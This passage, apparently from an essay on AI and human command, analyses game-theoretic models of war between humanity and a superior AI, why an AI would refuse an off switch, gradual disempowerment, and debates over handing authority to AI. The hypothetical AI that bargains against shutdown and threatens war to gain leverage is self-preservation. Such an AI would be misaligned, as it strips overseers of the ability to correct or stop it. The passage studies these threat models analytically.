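The model also applies only when both sides have something to fear from a war. Goldstein notes that people don't negotiate with ants before stepping on an anthill. A vastly superior AI might have as little reason to negotiate with people.

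### Why a settlement might fail

A settlement can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. The AI will accept no less than its own estimate of its chance of winning, minus 0.1 for the losses from war. Humanity will give no more than its estimate of the AI's chance of winning, plus 0.1.

| AI's estimate of its chances | Humanity's estimate of the AI's chances | Least the AI accepts | Most humanity gives | Settlement possible? |
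|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | No |

A deal is possible as long as the AI's estimate is no more than 0.2 above humanity's, because 0.2 is the total loss from the war. Goldstein gives several reasons to expect a bigger disagreement: there has never been such a war, nobody can convert a test score into a chance of victory, and both sides would have reason to bluff. He also thinks many people would assume that AI will always be docile, which would put them in the bottom row.

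A settlement can also fail because one side can't trust the other to keep it. Suppose the stake is worth 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war this year keeps it for both years. The AI has a 30% chance of winning a war this year, but it is improving so fast that it would have a 90% chance next year.

If humanity fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it waits, it can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI would expect 0.8 from fighting and would accept no less, which leaves humanity at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2, so humanity does better to attack now even if the AI offers it everything this year.

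Both sides would do better with a deal that gave humanity 1 this year and 0.4 next year than with a war now. Humanity would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and the AI would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. But the AI could get more than its promised 0.6 next year by threatening to fight, so humanity has no reason to believe the promise. In this example, humans therefore start the war while they still think they can win.

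An off switch is hard to bargain over for the same reason. An AI that accepted one would be much weaker in every later dispute and would have to trust people not to take advantage. Giving the AI a right to improve itself would instead shift power toward the AI. People need the off switch to stay in command, so they would be negotiating over one of the hardest issues to settle.

Once a war began, it could be hard to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Human armies have partly relied on obvious limits, such as coastlines, the distinction between soldiers and civilians, and the taboo on nuclear weapons. AI systems may have no civilians to protect, and their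 data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AI can do, limits on how fast it improves, and more trade between people and AI. Trade would give both sides more to lose from war. If each side's loss from fighting in the first example rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the range of acceptable settlements would widen from 0.6–0.8 to 0.5–0.9. He also suggests giving AI systems a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

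Some of these remedies would make conflict less likely but weaken human command. An AI with property, territory and a vote would have less reason to fight, but more power to refuse human orders. Slowing the growth of AI's abilities would protect both peace and command, but rival states would have to trust each other to do it.

### Losing command without a battle

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI trying to seize power, which they call gradual disempowerment. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to do what people want. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in others. For example, people with less money would have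 less political influence.

This is hard to prevent because it can happen without anyone deciding on it. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no central authority and no explicit goals, so it can lose control through many local choices to delegate, each sensible on its own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, describes a similar process on a smaller scale. If teams of people and AI worked more efficiently than people alone, competition would spread their work through the economy even if it no longer reflected the people's own values.

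In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes this conclusion. He accepts that most people might lose their wages and much of their influence. But he argues that some people would still own the companies and computers, and that governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let competition disempower them, especially if truthful AI advisers warned them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power in human hands.

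Kulveit replied that owning property protects people only while a state enforces their rights. A worker who loses her savings still has her wages, but someone who lives entirely off investments could lose everything. He also compared future leaders to the British king, who no longer controls the taxes that officials collect in his name. One reader objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. That is a good objection to the comparison, but it doesn't help the optimists much, because Parliament took power even from kings who knew they were losing it and fought back.

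Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat technology as almost unstoppable and leave out how people would react. He thinks people would interpret what was happening, organise against it and sometimes reverse it, and that the conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrived. There are already signs of resistance. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey from earlier in 2026 in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community.

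Jedlička is probably right that there would be a fight, but successful resistance depends on leverage. Strikes and soldiers' refusals to fire are effective because somebody needs those workers and soldiers. If AI could replace both, protesters would have much less to withhold, so people would do better to resist while institutions still needed them. Davidson expects a gradual process to give people time to understand it and respond. It would, but their power to respond might shrink each year.

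### Should people hand over decisions on purpose?

In November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources for this were unnamed, but she also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

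Leaders of rival companies had already objected to the general idea of handing society over to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept such a "handover", and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual one a "terrible idea".

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He opposes letting AI govern, but often supports letting it complete a task such as driving a car. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa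 Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. The report and the denial don't necessarily conflict, since employees can disagree with their chief executive, and his earlier remarks were mostly about particular uses of AI.

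Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task works well for a car, because the passenger still chooses where to go, but it is harder to apply in war. Choosing targets, allocating missiles and judging whether an enemy has surrendered are all tasks, and a government that delegated all of them might have little left to decide. Software development raises the same problem. Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of its code in September, and Amodei warns that AI could advance faster than people can control if it builds its successors with too little supervision.

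Davidson more directly defends handing over decisions. He thinks that AI with the right aims could govern more wisely and less selfishly than people, and that refusing to let it might be a grave mistake. If people could verify that an AI had those aims, this would be a serious moral argument for giving up command. People would still have command only if they could take the decisions back, and to do that they would need to understand what the AI was doing. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that in five to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

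### Which humans would be in command?

Humans could stay in command of AI even if only a few people held that command. If a president and a dozen officials controlled an obedient AI army, humans would still be in command, even if eight billion other people had no say in anything. This outcome is close to what Franzen fears most, and Davidson thinks it much more likely than a world in which nobody has power.

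AI would make it easier for such a group to rule. The group would no longer need soldiers, who might refuse an order, or millions of people to work and pay taxes. Making its AI forces corrigible would not prevent this, because they would still obey the group.

The danger that people will misuse AI doesn't make a conflict with AI itself less likely, because one could follow the other. A small group that seized power might remove the courts, journalists and officers who could have noticed that its AI forces were starting to behave strangely. The group would then depend on those forces to stay in power, so it could not switch them off, and it would have given everyone else good reason not to help.
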